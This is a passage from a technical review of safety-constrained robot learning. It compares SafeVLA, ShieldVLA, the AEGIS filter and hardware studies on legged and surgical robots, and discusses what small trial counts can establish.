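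Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of its success. The correlation between cost and success was −0.18 for SafeVLA, compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. They treat SafeVLA's correlation as absent because its p-value of 0.014 is above their threshold of 0.01. But that p-value is below the more common threshold of 0.05, so a fairer reading is that failure and danger are still linked in SafeVLA, though less strongly than in FLaRe.

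### New colours, lighting and instructions

SafeVLA often went over its training budget when its surroundings looked different. The table gives its average cost on each task. Zhang and colleagues published two figures for fetching under the original conditions, and the table uses the higher one.

| Conditions | Finding an object | Picking up an object | Fetching an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.854 | 0.372 | 8.984 |
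| New colours | 3.095 | 1.816 | 15.337 |
| New lighting | 2.490 | 0.687 | 8.516 |
| New materials | 2.983 | 0.638 | 8.244 |
| All three | 3.212 | 0.406 | 12.496 |
| Training budget | about 2.3 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

When all three changed, average cost on the object-finding task rose by 73%, from 1.854 to 3.212, while task success fell only from 86.5% to 81.7%, so monitoring success alone would barely have revealed the change. New colours alone put the robot over budget on all three tasks. On the pick-up and fetch tasks, they raised cost more than all three changes combined, which suggests that chance or a few bad episodes strongly affect these averages.

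Changing the instruction had similar effects when the task was to find an object. Replacing words with synonyms raised SafeVLA's cost to 2.51 and FLaRe's from 12.4 to 41.5. Changing the sentence structure raised SafeVLA's cost to 3.96. In a separate set of 81 unfamiliar types of scene, SafeVLA averaged 1.0 violation and FLaRe 10.5, with similar success rates of 39% and 37%. In new conditions, SafeVLA therefore stayed much safer than FLaRe, but its budget did not reliably limit its cost.

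### Training a robot to stay where safety is possible

ShieldVLA uses the worst moment ahead instead of a total or an average. Each moment has a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. It could be, for example, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. The value of a situation is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Leaving out a discount factor:

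V(s) = max over policies of [ minₜ ℓ(sₜ) ]

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall with a margin of 50 cm. If it brakes hard, the margin falls to 10 cm before the robot stops. The value is 10 cm, so the robot can still stay safe. At a higher speed, the same braking might take the margin, and therefore the value, down to −5 cm. A violation is then unavoidable, even though the robot is still 50 cm outside the forbidden zone. Safe moments can't offset the violation the way they could in an average. Control engineers call this analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

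A neural network called the safety critic learns to estimate the value of each action in each situation. The estimate determines how training changes the policy:

- If the estimate is above a small buffer, the software trains the policy with PPO for task reward alone.
- Otherwise, the software ignores reward and shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises the estimate most.

ShieldVLA trains a policy towards a safety rule for every step, but it does not enforce the rule while the robot works, because the robot then runs the policy without the critic.

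The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image. Tayal and Nambi get it from a general-purpose vision-language model, which scores each image for hazards such as nearness to an obstacle. They then calibrate the scores using one label per episode recording whether anything unsafe happened. The scores are weak evidence, since their ROC-AUC on the object-finding task was 0.548 and guessing would give 0.5.

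Replacing the image scores with a plain collision signal lowered the safe success rate from 54% to 31% for a small wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% for a robot arm, but raised it from 49% to 60% on the fetching task.

ShieldVLA also keeps a cost budget. Training adjusts a coefficient β, which sets the strength of the recovery updates, like a Lagrange multiplier. The budgets for finding and fetching are 2.32 and 8.67, which are 20% of FLaRe's costs, as in SafeVLA. But β never falls below 0.5, so training continues to correct actions that the critic rates as unsafe even when the average cost is within budget.

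### ShieldVLA's results

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on five simulated tasks, with 200 episodes per task. The table gives the safe success rate, which they call the success rate, followed by the cumulative cost. It omits a method based on a different kind of safety controller and a version of ShieldVLA that used exact distances on the first task.

| Task | No safety term | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | ShieldVLA's budget |
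|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car around obstacles | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 | 3.0 |
| Driving a wheeled robot to a ball | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 | 3.0 |
| Finding an object | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 | 2.32 |
| Fetching an object | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 | 8.67 |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 | 2.0 |

ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA on every task and a higher safe success rate, by 13 points on average. The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%. Three training runs of ShieldVLA on each task gave similar results, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points in safe success. With 200 episodes per method, chance could produce a lead about as large as the 9 points on finding an object, but the leads on fetching and on driving the wheeled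 robot are larger.

Even so, ShieldVLA exceeded its own budget on two tasks. Its cost was more than twice the limit on the wheeled-robot task and 75% over the limit on the arm task.

Tayal and Nambi trained the wheeled robot with the same critic used as a penalty, to separate the critic's effect from that of the two-part training. This version had a safe success rate of 33% and a cost of 7.80, compared with 54% and 6.90 for ShieldVLA and 34% and 14.6 for SafeVLA. The critic therefore seems to account for most of the fall in cost, while separating reward from recovery seems to account for the rise in safe success.

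The experiment doesn't test whether average budgets make robots cautious in safe places, although Tayal and Nambi present it as evidence against penalising the robot everywhere. The penalty is λ max(0, −Q), where Q is the critic's estimate, so it is zero wherever that estimate indicates a safe action, and both versions are trained for reward alone there. They differ mainly where the estimate indicates danger, because the penalised version is still trained for reward there while ShieldVLA is trained only for safety. The experiment is therefore good evidence, at least on this task, for ignoring reward during recovery.

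Tayal and Nambi tested stricter versions of an every-step rule on the car task by raising the buffer that the critic's estimate must exceed. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 increased safe success from 42% to 46% and reduced cost from 4.24 to 0.82. Raising it further to 0.15 reduced cost to 0.08, but safe success fell to 41%. With 200 episodes per setting, the 5-point drop could be chance, but the fall in cost is large. On this task, near-zero cost required little or no loss of safe success.

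### ShieldVLA without a guarantee

Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety claims as "empirical rather than formal". They prove that the exact value calculation converges, but the critic is a neural network trained on limited data and imperfect image scores.

The discount factor introduces another error. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable violation and −1 from then on. With the discount factor of 0.95 used for the wheeled robot, even the exact calculation gives a positive value, and so treats the situation as safe, if the violation is 14 or more steps away. That is 1.4 seconds at ten decisions per second. A slow robot can usually stop in that time, so it will seldom face an unavoidable collision that far ahead, but a fast or heavy robot might.

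The results under altered conditions are encouraging but uneven. When colours and lighting changed together, SafeVLA's cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. For the wheeled robot, both methods' costs rose by 55%, to 22.7 for SafeVLA and 10.7 for ShieldVLA. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more conservative in unfamiliar conditions and steers the policy into recovery sooner. However, they also say that the finished robot runs without the critic, which conflicts with this explanation.

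### How the definition of success changes the scores

On finding an object, Tayal and Nambi report that SafeVLA has a safe success rate of 59%, which counts only successes without a violation. Zhang and colleagues report a task success rate of 86.5%, which counts all successes. This difference in definition probably explains most of the gap. The average costs in the two papers are almost identical, at 1.82 and 1.854, so the robots seem to have behaved alike. If they did, about a third of SafeVLA's successes on this task included at least one violation. On fetching, where the two rates are 34% and 63.7%, the share would be nearly half.

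The stricter measure also shows how unevenly the violations behind an average can be spread across episodes. If at least 59% of SafeVLA's object-finding episodes had no violations, the remaining episodes averaged at least 4.4 violations each. This concentration is consistent with the first objection, though FLaRe's worst episodes were far worse.

The policy with no safety term fits this explanation less well. Tayal and Nambi report that it found the object without a violation in 45% of episodes, at an average cost of 13.2. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, SPOC had almost the same cost and a task success rate of 43%, including unsafe successes. If the two policies are the same, nearly every success must have been free of violations, which seems unlikely at such a high cost. The 45% may therefore include unsafe successes too. *ShieldVLA* defines success on the car task as simply reaching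 the goal, according to an appendix. If the 45% does include unsafe successes, ShieldVLA's real lead over this policy is larger than the published one.

Defining success to exclude unsafe episodes can change which policy appears better. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports task success separately from the share of episodes that succeed but are unsafe. On its household manipulation tasks, the VLA GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes and the VLA π0-FAST in 86.6%. Unsafe successes made up 24.0% and 15.0% of their episodes, respectively. Subtracting these leaves safe success rates of 70.2% and 71.6%, which puts π0-FAST slightly ahead.

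### A filter that corrects actions

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues designed, applies a rule at every step while the robot works and needs no further training of the policy. It works in four stages:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras convert it into a cloud of points in space.
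3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points and uses another to represent the gripper.
4. At each step, the software computes the distance h between the ellipsoids and finds the action closest to the VLA's choice that satisfies a limit on how fast h may shrink.

The limit in the last stage is called a control barrier function. With the settings that Hu and colleagues use, it is:

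rate of change of h ≥ −10h

At a distance of 5 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero distance the limit is zero. If the VLA's action already satisfies the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2% of each control cycle.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. This is a stronger guarantee than an average budget offers, but it covers only the gripper and one obstacle, so the arm's other links can still hit something. To remove errors, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud, so the obstacle's ellipsoid may be too small to enclose the real object.

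They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, the obstacle benchmark they built, using π0.5, a VLA with no safety training. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and the task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in identifying and locating obstacles, and some to the unprotected parts of the arm.

The AEGIS results don't include a safe success rate (the share of episodes that succeed without a collision), but they do set limits on it. Without the filter, it was at most 17.1%, the share of episodes that were collision-free. With the filter, it was at least 36.4%, the smallest possible overlap between the successful and the collision-free episodes. AEGIS therefore at least doubled this VLA's safe success rate.

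The benefit did not extend to the Long tasks, which require two placements in a row. Success on these tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle may leave the arm in a position that was rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The VLA may then behave erratically and never return to its task.

### Why SafeDojo measured a loss

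*SafeDojo* also tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, but in its experiment the filter reduced success. On Level I, with obstacles near the target, task success fell from 52.12% to 32.38% and safe success from 39.00% to 28.50%. On Level II, with obstacles farther away, task success fell from 52.12% to 33.13% and safe success from 43.38% to 30.50%.

The starting policies were very different. π0.5 collided in 83% of episodes, often knocking over obstacles or getting stuck on them, so a filter could prevent many task failures. The VLA in the *SafeDojo* experiment had learned from collision-free demonstrations and already avoided collisions in 64% of Level I episodes, averaged across tasks. The filter raised this to 82%. AEGIS had fewer failures to prevent here, but the arm could still end up in unfamiliar positions.

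This difference can't explain the whole loss. Without the filter, 13% of Level I episodes ended in success with a collision. Even if AEGIS had turned all of these into failures, task success would have fallen only to 39%. It fell to 32%, and safe success fell by more than 10 points, so AEGIS must have caused failures or collisions in some episodes that would otherwise have been both safe and successful.

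An oversized ellipsoid is one possible reason. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that a single ellipsoid exaggerates the size of hollow or indented objects and can leave the robot with almost no permitted actions. If the obstacle is next to the target object, its ellipsoid could stop the gripper from reaching the target. When the task was to put a carton of milk in a basket, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 62% to 98%, but success fell from 68% to 10%. The loss was almost as large on Level II, however, so obstacles close to the target can't be the only cause.

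Errors in locating obstacles may also contribute. On a similar task with orange juice, AEGIS reduced success from 30% to 2% and collision avoidance from 64% to 40%. A working filter should not increase collisions, so this result suggests that AEGIS was avoiding the wrong object or place, or moving other parts of the arm into the obstacle. *SafeDojo* argues that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration. It also tested AEGIS as a rival method, and someone more familiar with AEGIS might have set it up better.

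AEGIS also seems to have had a shorter time limit on the Long tasks. On two Long tasks where it never succeeded, its episodes averaged exactly 500 steps, while the unfiltered policy averaged over 530 on one of them. But the Long tasks are only a quarter of the total, and without them AEGIS's Level I success still fell from about 54% to 39%.

A later test supports the idea that the starting policy matters. *WBAG* (2026) tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with a policy that, on one set of tasks, kept the scene safe in only 23.75% of episodes. AEGIS raised this to 83.50%, close to the results of Hu and colleagues on the same set. The simulator supplied the obstacle's identity, which removed one source of error. A filter that also protected the rest of the arm and the object in the gripper reached 98.00%, so many of the remaining collisions with AEGIS probably involved what it left unprotected.

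*SafeDojo* also compares an every-step filter, AEGIS, directly with an average budget by training the same starting policy with SafeVLA's method. On Level I, AEGIS avoided collisions in 82% of episodes and SafeVLA in 71%, but SafeVLA had a higher safe success rate, at 45.0% compared with 28.5% for AEGIS. SafeVLA's result is more useful for a robot that can try again. Where a collision could injure someone, AEGIS's lower collision rate might be worth the extra failures, although colliding in 18% of episodes would still be unacceptable.

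Designers can combine the two methods. Hu and colleagues recommend adding training data from the unfamiliar positions that AEGIS puts the robot in. Designers could collect this data by leaving AEGIS on during reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to finish its task after a correction.

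## Tests on physical robots

Real motors, sensors and floors differ from simulated ones, and every attempt on a physical robot takes time and can break something. Most hardware tests therefore consist of a few training runs or a few dozen attempts per task. They show fairly well whether the limits used in training still hold after training, but none of the tests described here compares a fixed penalty with a budget on the same physical robot.

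### Robots that learned on the hardware

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test at DeepMind on a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm held a 5 cm cube and had to bring it to a target position behind a row of obstacles. It also had to keep at least one marker on the cube in a camera's view 95% of the time, which allows 1.5 seconds out of view in a 30-second episode. A neural network produced a separate multiplier for each situation, so training could put more weight on visibility where the obstacles might block the view.

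The arm learned to keep the cube visible in about 200 training steps, then learned to reach the target over the next 2,000 or so. It moved around the outline of the obstacles and turned its wrist to keep the cube facing the camera. Visibility stayed almost constant at the limit. The obstacles never moved. The main results are learning curves and one example run, with no success rate over a stated number of trials. The test also didn't involve a dangerous violation, because losing sight of a cube is harmless.

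Falls are more serious. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, without simulation. They limited the tilt of its body to 15° forwards or backwards and 30° sideways, and enforced the limits with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier acted on the average margin between the tilt and its limit, so safe moments could offset unsafe ones. For example, two steps with the body level, each 15° within the pitch limit, make up for one step pitched at 45°, which is 30° over it.

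Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in an hour and a half. Nobody had to touch the robot in two of the three training runs, and in the third someone freed it twice from a corner. An earlier system for the same robot, from *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), needed hundreds of manual resets. On a foam mattress and on rubber doormats, the newer system took about five hours and needed 20 to 30 resets.

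Much of this improvement came from features other than the tilt limit. The software chose the walking direction that would bring the robot back towards the middle of the training area, and a hand-designed routine stood it up after each fall. The number of manual resets is therefore a poor measure of how often the robot fell.

Ha and colleagues compared falls under different safety methods only in simulation, with five training runs for each. The robot fell about 40 times while learning with the adaptive multiplier and over 100 times with no safety term. A fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1 led to fewer falls than the multiplier, but a coefficient of 100 reduced the reward. They argue for the multiplier because searching for the right coefficient on a physical robot is impractical. Testing ten coefficients would take 15 hours of walking, and the bad ones would cause extra falls. A team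 with a reasonable simulator could search in simulation first, although Ha and colleagues chose the mattress and doormats partly because such surfaces are hard to simulate.

### A surgical arm with a second policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate policy to avoid violations. The task policy learns from reward alone. A safety critic estimates the chance that the task policy's next action will lead to a violation, giving less weight to later violations. If the estimate is above a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.

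Recovery RL trained the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any of the red obstacles around it. The robot used images from an overhead camera, and the episode ended if it touched an obstacle. The comparison methods were a Lagrangian method and training with no safety term, and each method had three training runs. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations during training was about three times that of the next best method.

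This ratio measures efficiency, not safety. A robot with 30 successes and 10 collisions has about the same ratio as one with 300 successes and 100 collisions. In this experiment, though, Recovery RL generally had both more successes and fewer violations than the other methods.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested a fixed penalty, but only in simulation, so it is unknown whether it would have matched the Lagrangian method on the physical arm. They included it because of its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". The best coefficient ranged from 20 on one task to 3,000 on another.

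The researchers steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle to collect the examples of violations needed to train the safety critic. Of the 6,000 recorded steps, 649 contained a violation. Causing violations on purpose is acceptable with plastic obstacles and a person watching, but not with a patient. Even after this training, every violation during the task under Recovery RL happened while the recovery policy was inactive. With the settings used, an exact critic would have activated the recovery policy five steps before a collision that was otherwise certain. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's estimate was the weak point.

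### Limits carried over from simulation

Most walking robots now learn in simulation and then run the finished policy on the hardware. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained policies this way for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They used only three reward terms, for following speed commands, keeping torque low and moving smoothly. They set eleven limits to cover everything else, including joint angles, contact between the body and the ground, and the timing of the steps.

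The algorithm uses a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. It adds the logarithm of the unused part of each budget to the objective, so the pressure to reduce cost doubles whenever the unused part halves. If a policy is over budget, the algorithm sets a temporary limit slightly above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves.

Kim and colleagues ran two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on stairs, steep slopes, loose planks and piles of leaves. They checked three of the limits using about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor readings from Raibo. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all far below the limit of 0.025. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a physical robot can stay within budgets set in a simulator.

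A limit of 0.025 allows one joint to be out of range 30% of the time, because each of the 12 joints adds 1/12 to the cost while it is outside its range. If only one joint was out of range at a time, Raibo had a joint outside its angle range about 8% of the time and outside its torque range about 2% of the time. Some of these ranges describe desirable movement rather than the point at which a part would break. The other eight limits, including the one on body contact, were not checked because the robot's sensors don't measure those quantities directly.

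There is less hardware evidence for VLAs. *SafeDojo* trained a policy to a cost budget inside a world model, then tested it on a physical Franka arm. Across five tasks, the policy had a task success rate of 76% and a safe success rate of 70%, so about 6% of attempts succeeded with a violation. The number of trials was limited, as the paper acknowledges. Even with 100 trials, a measured rate of 70% would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues also transferred SafeVLA to a physical robot as a demonstration, but they did not report success or violation rates.

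### Violations that reduce future reward

Another way to train with limits is to make each violation reduce the reward the robot can still earn. *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), does this in proportion to the size of the violation. At each step, the software divides the robot's violation of each limit by the largest recent violation of that limit, then multiplies the result by a maximum that the designer sets for that limit. It takes the highest result across all the limits, δ, and multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ.

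Suppose the maximum δ is 0.25 and a motor exceeds its torque limit by half the largest recent excess. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its future reward. In simulation, the robot learned nothing under the simpler rule of ending all future reward at any violation, because an untrained robot always violates some limit and so never received a reward.

CaT has no budget for the share of time the robot spends in violation. The designer chooses how much reward a violation removes, and the robot's violation rate follows from that choice, as with a fixed penalty. The automatic rescaling makes the choice easier because the maximum reduction doesn't depend on the units of torque or speed.

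Chane-Sane and colleagues tested three versions of the policy on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres of torque. They trained each version four times, and each trained policy attempted every obstacle ten times, for a total of 40 attempts per obstacle for each version. The first version earned reward for following speed commands, while the second treated the commands as a further limit. Both applied style limits, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. The third version applied the style limits everywhere. The table gives the success rate, then the share of time in which at least one motor exceeded its torque limit.

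| Obstacle | Speed as a reward | Speed as a limit | Style limits everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85%, 1.8% | 40%, 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95%, 1.2% | 30%, 2.0% |
| High platform | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85%, 3.4% | 17.5%, 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4%, 0.5% | 90.6%, 1.7% | 34.4%, 3.7% |

The first two versions differ by 11 points on average, but nearly all of the difference comes from the sideways stairs. On the other three obstacles together, they succeeded in 110 and 111 of 120 attempts. The version with speed as a reward often did not attempt the sideways climb. When speed is a limit, standing still violates it, so the robot has more incentive to attempt the climb. That version also exceeded the torque limit more than three times as often.

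The robot's map of the terrain came from motion-capture cameras and prior knowledge of the course, not from its own sensors. It would not have these sources elsewhere.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) specify the whole task with limits and give each limit a Lagrange multiplier, so training sets the weights between objectives. They report that a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs learned to stand up this way, a movement that was hard to obtain with hand-designed rewards, but their abstract gives no success rate. When a task is specified only by limits, a policy that meets them all gains nothing by improving further. If no policy can meet them all, the multipliers keep rising.

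Other recent designs keep a reward and treat hardware limits as constraints. *LoComposition* (2026), on four-legged walking, writes the robot's operating limits as constraints and minimises energy use, without rewarding a particular gait style. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies constrained training to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on points instead of flat feet.

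### Changing the limits on a physical robot

None of these studies trained a policy under several sizes of the same budget and then measured success on the hardware. They therefore leave open how much task success a physical robot loses as its budget tightens, and simulation results may not carry over.

Kim and colleagues changed limits between training runs. They made a physical robot bound instead of trot by altering the required step timing, and made it crawl under an obstacle by lowering the permitted body height. These demonstrations show that a designer can direct behaviour through limits, but they include no success rates.

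The version of CaT that applies style limits everywhere is closer to a test of stricter rules. Extending the limits lowered average success to 34.4%, from 79.4% for the lower-scoring of the other two versions. With 160 attempts per version, chance can't plausibly explain a 45-point gap. The limits themselves, rather than a training failure, probably caused much of the drop, because they allow the body to tilt by only about 6°, and a robot must tilt further to climb a platform as high as its own body.

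The extra limits also made the robot worse at obeying the torque limit, which it exceeded 3.7% of the time. CaT's formula may explain this, because δ depends only on the worst violation at each step. A robot that has to tilt too far anyway may therefore lose no additional reward by also overloading a motor. Adding a limit the robot cannot meet can weaken the enforcement of an important one.

### Hand-weighted penalties that work

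Many successful walking robots have learned without formal limits. Kim and colleagues cite controllers that cross slippery, rocky hills and run on soft beach sand, each trained with a weighted sum of 6 to 14 reward terms. Some of these terms penalise effort, slipping or jerky movement. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a budget would add.

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained the Minitaur robot to run as fast as possible, with a penalty on energy use. Learning worked over a wide range of penalty coefficients, so the researchers used 0.008 in all their experiments without tuning it.

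Bohez and colleagues found the coefficient harder to choose for a simulated Minitaur, because they wanted it to walk at moderate speeds. When the reward for speed had no upper limit, a coefficient of 0.003 made the robot stand still, while 0.001 made it run to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. A threefold change moved the robot from one extreme to the other, much as in the two-route example. Capping the reward at the target speed helped, but for a target of 0.5 metres per second, the best fixed coefficients still overshot by 0.13. The constrained method overshot by 0.05 and used less power. Almost any coefficient may work for a designer who wants an extreme, such as top speed, but a designer who wants an intermediate level has to search for a coefficient that produces it.

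The search for coefficients can be long with a dozen terms, and Kim and colleagues write that it often takes several months. In their example, a simulated robot had to trot without dragging its body or slipping. They needed nine rounds of adjustment with penalties and three with limits. In the penalty version, they raised the coefficient for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, and reduced the one for slipping after it began to slow the robot down. The example comes from advocates of limits and was not a timed trial with several engineers. Some of their limits also needed adjusting, and they set two of them by looking at the logs of earlier training.

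Well-tuned penalties can work as well as limits on the robot they were tuned for. When Kim and colleagues used the same kind of speed reward for both methods on a simulated Raibo, the average errors in following speed commands were almost equal, at 0.359 with penalties and 0.367 with limits. The policy trained with penalties also met all the physical limits. But when they used the same settings to train ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy, the penalty policy followed commands poorly, while the one trained with limits still worked. Penalties therefore look most attractive to a team with one robot and time to tune them.

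A robot can climb stairs reliably while exceeding a motor's torque limit at every step, and only a record of the torque would show it. Kim et al. and Chane-Sane et al. recorded torque for their constrained policies. Neither group published the same readings for a physical robot trained with hand-weighted penalties, so the hardware evidence doesn't show whether penalised robots exceed their limits more often than constrained ones.

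Engineers also rely on protections outside the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues set Minitaur's motors to respond softly so that its legs would give way on impact. *Sim-to-Real* ended a training episode when the simulated robot tilted more than about 29°. Such measures may prevent more damage than either a penalty or a budget, and they make it harder to attribute a robot's safety record to its training objective.

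### How much a few dozen trials can show

If a robot's true violation rate is p per trial, the chance that it completes 50 trials without a violation is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a robot that passes all 50 trials could still have a violation rate near 6%. At that rate, a household robot doing 20 tasks a day would average more than one violation a day.

The calculation applies to success rates too. Trained with speed as a reward, Solo-12 climbed the stairs forwards in all 40 attempts, but its true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The uncertainty is greater than that figure suggests, because the 40 attempts came from only four trained policies on one staircase. If one training run in ten produces a policy that fails on stairs, a test of four policies will miss the problem about two times in three.

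Results from three training runs are even weaker evidence. Minitaur learned to walk without human help in two of three runs, but a method that works only 50% of the time would have a 50% chance of at least two successes in three.

Continuous measurements give more information per trial. In 25 minutes, Raibo made about 150,000 decisions, enough for a useful estimate of how often its joints left their permitted ranges outdoors. But 25 minutes was too short to establish a low rate of falls, since a robot that didn't fall in that time could still average one fall every eight minutes.

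For rare harms, a team can therefore learn more from recording near misses than from counting accidents. Fifty trials with no collision give only the 6% bound on the collision rate. If the team also records the smallest distance to an obstacle in each trial, it can see whether the robot always stayed at least 10 cm away or repeatedly came within a few millimetres. Estimating a collision rate from those distances requires assumptions about how the robot behaves in situations the trials didn't include.
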